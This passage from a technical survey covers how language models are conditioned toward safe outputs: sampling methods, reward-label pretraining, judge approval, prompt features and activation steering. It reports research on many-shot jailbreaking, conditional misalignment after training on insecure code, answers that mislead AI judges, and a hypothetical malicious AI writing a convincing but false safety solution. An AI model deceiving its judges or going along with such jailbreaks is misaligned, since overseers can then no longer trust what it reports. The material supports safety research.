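| 2 | −0.346 | −0.233 | 0.113 |

At K = 1 the sampler returns an unsteered answer, and the gap equals the sum of the two divergences between prior and posterior.

A lower bound alone can mislead. If a sampler never finds one of two equally likely styles of safe answer, its estimate of log Z can look stable even though it is 0.69 too low. Half the time, the planted sample comes from the missing style and exposes the error. Filtering supplies exact samples to plant on ordinary prompts, but when safe answers are too rare for filtering to find, a developer has only the lower bound.

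With log Z known, one can also measure how far a trained model is from its target. Zhao and colleagues did this for several training methods on two tasks, writing toxic stories and filling in 15 tokens before a given ending. Contrastive twist learning and FUDGE both learn a ψ, and the researchers tested them by drawing from the resulting proposal without resampling. PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, minimises reverse KL, while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises forward KL.

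| Method | Toxic, KL(model ‖ target) | Toxic, KL(target ‖ model) | Infilling, KL(model ‖ target) | Infilling, KL(target ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 1.11 | 1.07 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 | 60.9 | 19.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 1.12 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

On toxic stories, PPO came closest to the target in the direction it optimises but did worse than DPG and contrastive learning in the other direction, as expected if it leaves out some kinds of story. On infilling, every method was far from the target. DPG did best, probably because exact samples were available for training.

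### Sampling bad outputs to train them away

The same tools can find unsafe outputs so that training can suppress them. Ordinary RL directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* therefore trains a second model to produce the outputs the first should avoid. The second model's target is the first model's current distribution multiplied by exp(−βr), where r is the reward and β is now a multiplier, so a large β favours low rewards. Importance weights correct the second model's samples towards this target, and each training step then lowers the probability of those samples under the first model.

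This signal does not fade as bad outputs become rarer. If the target consists of all outputs below a reward threshold, the added term is the gradient of log P(bad), whereas ordinary RL follows something closer to the gradient of P(bad). Under the added term, cutting the probability from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 therefore counts as much as cutting it from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The term also changes the objective, so training no longer targets the usual tilted distribution.

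The first experiment was small enough to compute the probability of bad outputs exactly. The model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, and a list of mostly swear words defined bad outputs. Standard RL reduced their probability quickly and then almost stopped, while the new method kept reducing it and reached a much lower level at nearly the same average reward.

The larger experiments used a 135-million-parameter model that wrote up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 100, each trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model, on a scale from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger one, on a scale from about −10 to 10. For a given average return, which includes the KL penalty, the method gave fewer bad responses than the RL baselines, though for the smaller model this held only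 at the lower rates of bad output. The method made half as many updates to the main model as the baselines did, because training its second model used the rest of the sampling budget.

These tests cannot establish very low failure rates. Each larger model was evaluated on 2,500 prompts with four samples each, and even if none of those 10,000 samples failed, the true failure rate could still be about three in 10,000. The method also appeared to resist an attack that appends an optimised ten-token suffix to the prompt, but the test covered only ten prompts, so each result changes the measured rate by ten percentage points.

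An earlier version of the method applied ordinary RL to the bad samples and compared each with the average bad sample. This rewarded outputs that were less bad than average, so the model learned to produce them. With weaker KL penalties, the method did not match baselines that trained for twice as many passes. The second model generates harmful text, and the paper acknowledges that this is a risk if someone steals or releases a capable version.

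### How small value errors build up

Token-by-token steering multiplies many estimates together, so errors too small to notice at one step can matter over a long text. Suppose two tokens, a and b, are equally likely and equally safe at every position, but the scorer's estimate is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a. The sampler then picks a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is about 0.26 after 200 tokens and about 0.71 after 2,000.

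Final importance weights can correct this, but they become uneven. If random errors typically change a text's weight by about 10% at each token, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2 after 400 tokens. A batch of 100 texts is then equivalent to only about two equally weighted ones. If the typical change is 5%, the batch is equivalent to about 37.

Resampling during generation helps if the estimates are consistent enough. Besides their lower bound, Zhu and Lu prove that sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time if the relative mismatch ε between one step and the next is at most of order 1/T for a text of T tokens. This is because a mismatch of ε at every step compounds to (1 + ε)^T, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1/T for any long text. A scorer for 1,000-token answers would therefore need consecutive estimates that agree to within a few tenths of a percent, which is demanding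 for a learned network.

### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues relax this requirement by letting the sampler delete tokens. Their algorithm is a random walk over partial texts, based on a method that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 for counting problems. At each step, the program compares the possible moves by weight:

add a token: p(token | prefix) · V(new prefix)

delete the last token: V(current prefix)

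Here V is the estimated value. The program picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. At a finished text, V is the actual likelihood, and the program can only move back.

In the long run, the walk moves from a prefix to its extension as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the extension's prior probability times its estimated value. A finished text x is connected to only one prefix, so the walk visits x at a rate proportional to p(x) · p(safe | x). The walk therefore visits finished texts exactly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, regardless of errors in the intermediate values.

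Suppose the scorer gives token A a value of 0.45 instead of the correct 0.9, and correctly gives B 0.3. Token-by-token sampling then picks A 60% of the time instead of 75%. The walk also picks A first 60% of the time, but it can then back up. After A, it continues with a weight of 0.9 and backs up with a weight of 0.45, while after B the two weights are equal, so it backs up from B more often than from A. If the walk stops at the first finished text, that text begins with A 67% of the time, so part of the bias remains. Over a long run, the share reaches the correct 75%.

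Errors in the values can still make the walk slow. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, the number of steps needed to get close to the target grows roughly with the square of the text's length. The scorer in the example with tokens a and b meets this condition at any length. Zhu and Lu's lower bound is consistent with this theorem because it allows small mismatches to add up in one direction until the estimates are wrong by an enormous factor.

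In tests on synthetic strings and language tasks, the walk outperformed simpler ways of using the same kind of scorer on several measures. But it takes many steps. When the scorer's values are exact, the walk is equally likely to add or delete a token, so the text's length drifts at random and a 1,000-token answer takes on the order of a million steps. Backtracking therefore makes sense only when safe answers are too rare for filtering and the scorer is roughly right everywhere.

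### Particles for diffusion models

Diffusion models allow the same correction, with noisy images as particles. The program can use DPS as the proposal, weight each step by the formula above, and replace the point estimate with the true likelihood at the end. Correcting only at the end may not be enough. In Porteous and colleagues' two-mode test, exact sampling puts half the samples in the lower mode, but DPS puts only 0.93% there, so each lower-mode sample needs about 106 times the weight of an upper-mode one. A batch of 100 DPS samples has none from the lower mode 39% of the time, and weighting cannot then restore that mode. Resampling during generation can preserve lower-mode samples while some still exist, but it requires running many copies of the generator.

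### A better sampler for the same likelihood

Every method that converges to a posterior converges to the one defined by the likelihood it is given. On the earlier hostile prompt, one answer in 1,000 is safe, and one in 10,000 is harmful but certain to pass the classifier. Suppose a developer draws up to n answers, returns the first that passes, and refuses if none do.

| Draws allowed | Refusals | Harmful answers |
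|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.3% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 6.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 9.1% |

The last row is the exact posterior. More computation brings the output distribution closer to its target but also makes harmful answers 57 times as common. Sequential Monte Carlo or backtracking would reach the same 9.1% with less computation. On prompts like this one, limiting the search protects users from the classifier's mistakes. A developer who removes the limit needs a classifier that stays accurate on the rare answers the search will find.

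## Conditioning through reward labels, prompts and activations

The samplers described so far need a separate scorer and extra computation for every answer. A developer can instead move this work into training, so that the network itself produces posterior samples. The developer labels each training text with its score, trains the network on the labelled texts, and later generates text under the label "safe". Prompts and changes to a network's internal activations can also act as conditions, but it is harder to tell what they condition on.

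### Training on labelled texts

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on labelled texts gives the exact posterior. Next-token training teaches the network how texts with each label continue, and texts labelled "safe" follow the prior conditioned on that label. In the earlier example of tokens A and B, 75% of the texts labelled "safe" begin with A, so the network learns the exact steering probability without estimating any values.

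Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, applied this idea to games and robot control. It labels recorded episodes with their return, which is the total reward, and then generates actions under a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal result as

p(action | state, return) = p(action | state) · p(return | state, action) / p(return | state)

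This is the rule for exact next-token steering, with the recorded behaviour as the prior. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to several returns at once, so a developer can request a value for each objective.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to label each sentence of the pretraining text as good or bad, then trained models with 124 million parameters on the labeled text. The average toxicity score of 4,096 samples generated with the "good" label was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Labeling the bad text instead of deleting it let the models still learn from it. However, the same classifier supplied the labels and the final scores, so the result does not cover toxicity that the classifier misses.

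Later methods use other labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels training texts with their web source. Prompting the trained model with "en.wikipedia.org" then lowers toxicity more than the same prompt does in an ordinary model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning tag only into unsafe text, and uses a search procedure during generation to avoid continuations likely to contain the tag.

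*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback as the label. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 68.5% of a set of mathematics problems when the prompt included fully positive feedback and 17.1% when it included fully negative feedback, compared with 63.8% before training. The model had clearly learned to use the label, which included learning to produce bad answers on request.

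### Luck and missing examples

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove when an agent will achieve the return it conditions on. Let H be the number of steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Let α be the share of recorded episodes that reach the requested return, and ε the largest probability that an action has anything other than its usual result. If the program also subtracts rewards from the request as the agent earns them, the average return falls short of the request by at most

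ε (1/α + 2) H²

With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one episode in 1,000 reaches the requested return, the bound rises to about 100, which is uninformative because it exceeds the possible maximum of 10.

Near-determinism matters because a high return can come from luck, as in the earlier example of an agent that runs a risky command. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a reliable action succeeds 90% of the time and an unreliable one succeeds 10% of the time. The recorded agent chose the reliable action in only 10% of episodes. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successes, and an agent that conditions on success picks each one half the time. It succeeds in 50% of episodes, but would succeed in 90% if it always chose the reliable action. More data would not help, because the network has already learned the correct conditional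 distribution.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a similar gambling example, where one action always pays 1 and another pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. An agent asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. They group episodes so that the group gives no information about the environment's luck, then label each episode with its group's average return. In experiments, this raised the average return from −0.02 to the maximum of 1.0 in the gambling task, and from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a random opponent.

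Writing a single text involves no such luck, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. But the label can depend on luck, such as whether a human rater overlooks a mistake. Other people's actions are another source of luck, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with random outcomes. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice and the user ignores it, the conversation is labeled safe when the label is based on the outcome.

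Even when outcomes don't depend on luck, good examples may be too rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which a better branch gives a reward of 1 per rewarded step and a worse one gives 0.5, but the recorded agent rarely takes the rewarded action on the better branch. Requesting a return of 5 makes the worse branch about 98 times as likely as the better one. In a 20-step episode, the better branch becomes more likely only if the requested return is above 10, and fewer than one in ten billion recorded episodes reaches that. Methods that learn the value of each step avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different episodes.

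If the data contain no example of the requested return, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a careless user could request rewards far above any in the training data. With a "safe" label, this risk arises mainly on hostile prompts, where the training data may contain no safe answer and the network has to generalise from how it answers other prompts.

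### "Safe" and "judged safe"

A label records somebody's judgement, so conditioning on the label "safe" means generating texts that a judge would call safe. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are careful and 90% are careless, and a judge approves 95% of the careful answers and 60% of the careless ones. The judge then approves 63.5% of all answers, and the share of careful answers among those is 0.095/0.635, or 15%, compared with the 100% that conditioning on care itself would give.

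*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same distinction with the example of a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. A predictive model can condition on the camera showing the diamond, but not on the diamond being there. The condition still holds if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

One remedy is to require several approvals. If the judges' errors are independent, ten approvals raise the share of careful answers to 92%. But this calculation leaves out answers that mislead the judges. Suppose one answer in 1,000 misleads every judge into approving it.

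| Approvals required | Careful | Careless | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 37% | under 0.001% | 63% |

Conditioning on a moderate number of approvals mostly removes careless answers, while conditioning on a very large number favours the answers that judges approve most reliably, no matter how rare they were at first. Raising the likelihood of one approval to the power 100 has the same effect as conditioning on a very large number.

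Repeated training can apply such a power unintentionally. After initially training a model, Luo and colleagues generate answers conditioned on positive feedback, collect new feedback on them, and train again. If the positive feedback were the same every round and the model learned perfectly, each round would multiply the probability of each answer by the likelihood of that feedback again. When the feedback included praise for concision, answers became shorter and shorter, and training became unstable. Removing comments about length from the feedback fixed this.

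The full method averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%, but its answers received lower scores from the AI judge that both methods used in training. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method exploits the judge less. They assume the feedback is not deceptive, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may also learn to follow incorrect ones.

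*Conditioning Predictive Models* extends the argument to very capable models. If a developer conditions on a complete solution to AI safety appearing within a year, honest human researchers are unlikely to have written it. A malicious AI that wrote a convincing but false solution is also unlikely, but may be the more likely explanation. The model might then predict what such an AI would write, even if the model itself has no harmful aims. Conditioning on a reward leaves similar doubt about the source, because a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful can earn the same score.

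The paper proposes conditioning on more observations, such as detailed reviews and endorsements from known experts, or on metadata such as the date and web address. These help only to the extent that a misleading text would fail the extra checks, so they add little if a deceiver can fake them all. If each of ten independent audits had a 50% chance of catching a misleading answer in the example above, passing all ten would cut the weight of such answers about a thousandfold.

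Another response is to limit the reward and keep a KL penalty. In the example, one approval can then make an answer at most 1.6 times as likely as before. This limits the misleading answers but leaves most of the careless ones. A developer can also request only what capable people could plausibly produce, which makes honest authors a more likely explanation but makes the model less useful than it could be.

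The argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how much probability a model gives to deceptive sources. The table does not depend on malicious AIs, because an answer can mislead a judge by sounding confident.

### Prompts and hidden labels

An ordinary language model has no reliable label to condition on, so it has to guess from the text what kind of source it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as

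p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

where the sum is over possible features f of the source, such as its website or tone. Whoever writes the text can therefore change the probabilities of these features. If a system prompt gives a safe source a probability of 95%, and an attacker adds text that is 100 times as likely to come from an unsafe source, the probability falls to 16%.

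Castillo and colleagues supply the features through a separate encoder rather than in the text. The encoder reads a list of 844 possible features, each marked as present, absent or unspecified, and the text generator can read the encoder's output but cannot change it. In their tests, the 3-billion-parameter model could be steered about as strongly as a standard chat model of similar size and resisted hostile prompts much better. But when nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from the preceding text, so whoever wrote that text regains some influence.

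Labels can also fail to confine bad behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them as Python strings. The formatting served as evidence that the question belonged with the insecure code.

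They also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers train on bad behaviour together with an instruction that permits it. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the instruction, much as a "bad" label would. The bad behaviour disappeared from ordinary tests but returned under prompts similar in form to the instruction, including some with the opposite meaning. Generating under "good" is therefore safer than generating with no label, but it does not remove what the network learned under "bad".

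### A Bayesian model of prompts and activation steering

Activation steering changes a network's activations while it runs. A common method averages the activations on examples of some behaviour, subtracts the average on contrasting examples, and adds m times the difference to the activations at one layer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that character traits correspond to directions in activation space, and that these directions emerge early in training and can be used to steer behaviour.

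Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe prompting and activation steering with one formula. They treat the network's output as depending on the probability of a hidden concept c, such as a certain personality, given the prompt. If the prompt contains N examples of the concept, its log odds are

log( p(c | prompt) / p(not c | prompt) ) = b + γ N^(1−α) + a·m

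Here b is the log prior odds, γ measures the evidence from the examples, and a measures the effect of steering. An ideal Bayesian calculation with independent examples would add the same evidence for each one. The exponent α makes later examples contribute less, because earlier experiments found that language models learn from examples at a decreasing rate.

The steering term comes from assuming that a linear classifier can compute the concept's log odds from the activations. Moving the activations in the concept's direction then adds an amount proportional to m to those log odds, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the prior odds.

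The formula makes three predictions. The probability of the behaviour should follow an S-shaped curve as N^(1−α) grows, and another as m grows. The two effects should also add up in log odds, which determines the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = ( −(a·m + b) / γ )^(1/(1−α))

For instance, let b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour has a probability of 27% after 25 examples, and the transition comes at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds raises the probability at 25 examples to 73% and moves the transition to 16. Subtracting 2 instead moves the transition to 64.

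Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. They used up to 128 examples and fitted a, b, γ and α to the average behaviour. For steering strengths left out of the fit, predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98. The correlation for the transition points was 0.97, which is stronger evidence because many S-shaped curves would fit the probabilities well. Results were similar for Gemma-2-9B and somewhat weaker for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose transition points correlated at 0.91. The formula also predicted the probabilities well for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

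These results help explain many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. According to the formula, steering against the behaviour only increases the number of examples the attacker needs.

The formula holds only for moderate values of m, so stronger steering does not solve the problem. Beyond that range, the answers approach an even split between yes and no, despite many examples. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini, and where it did work, it usually worked in only one or a few layers. Bigelow and colleagues do not know how the networks do the calculation, and their theory covers only a choice between a concept and its absence. The fit also cannot show that steering changes the prior, because a fixed amount of extra evidence would give the same formula.
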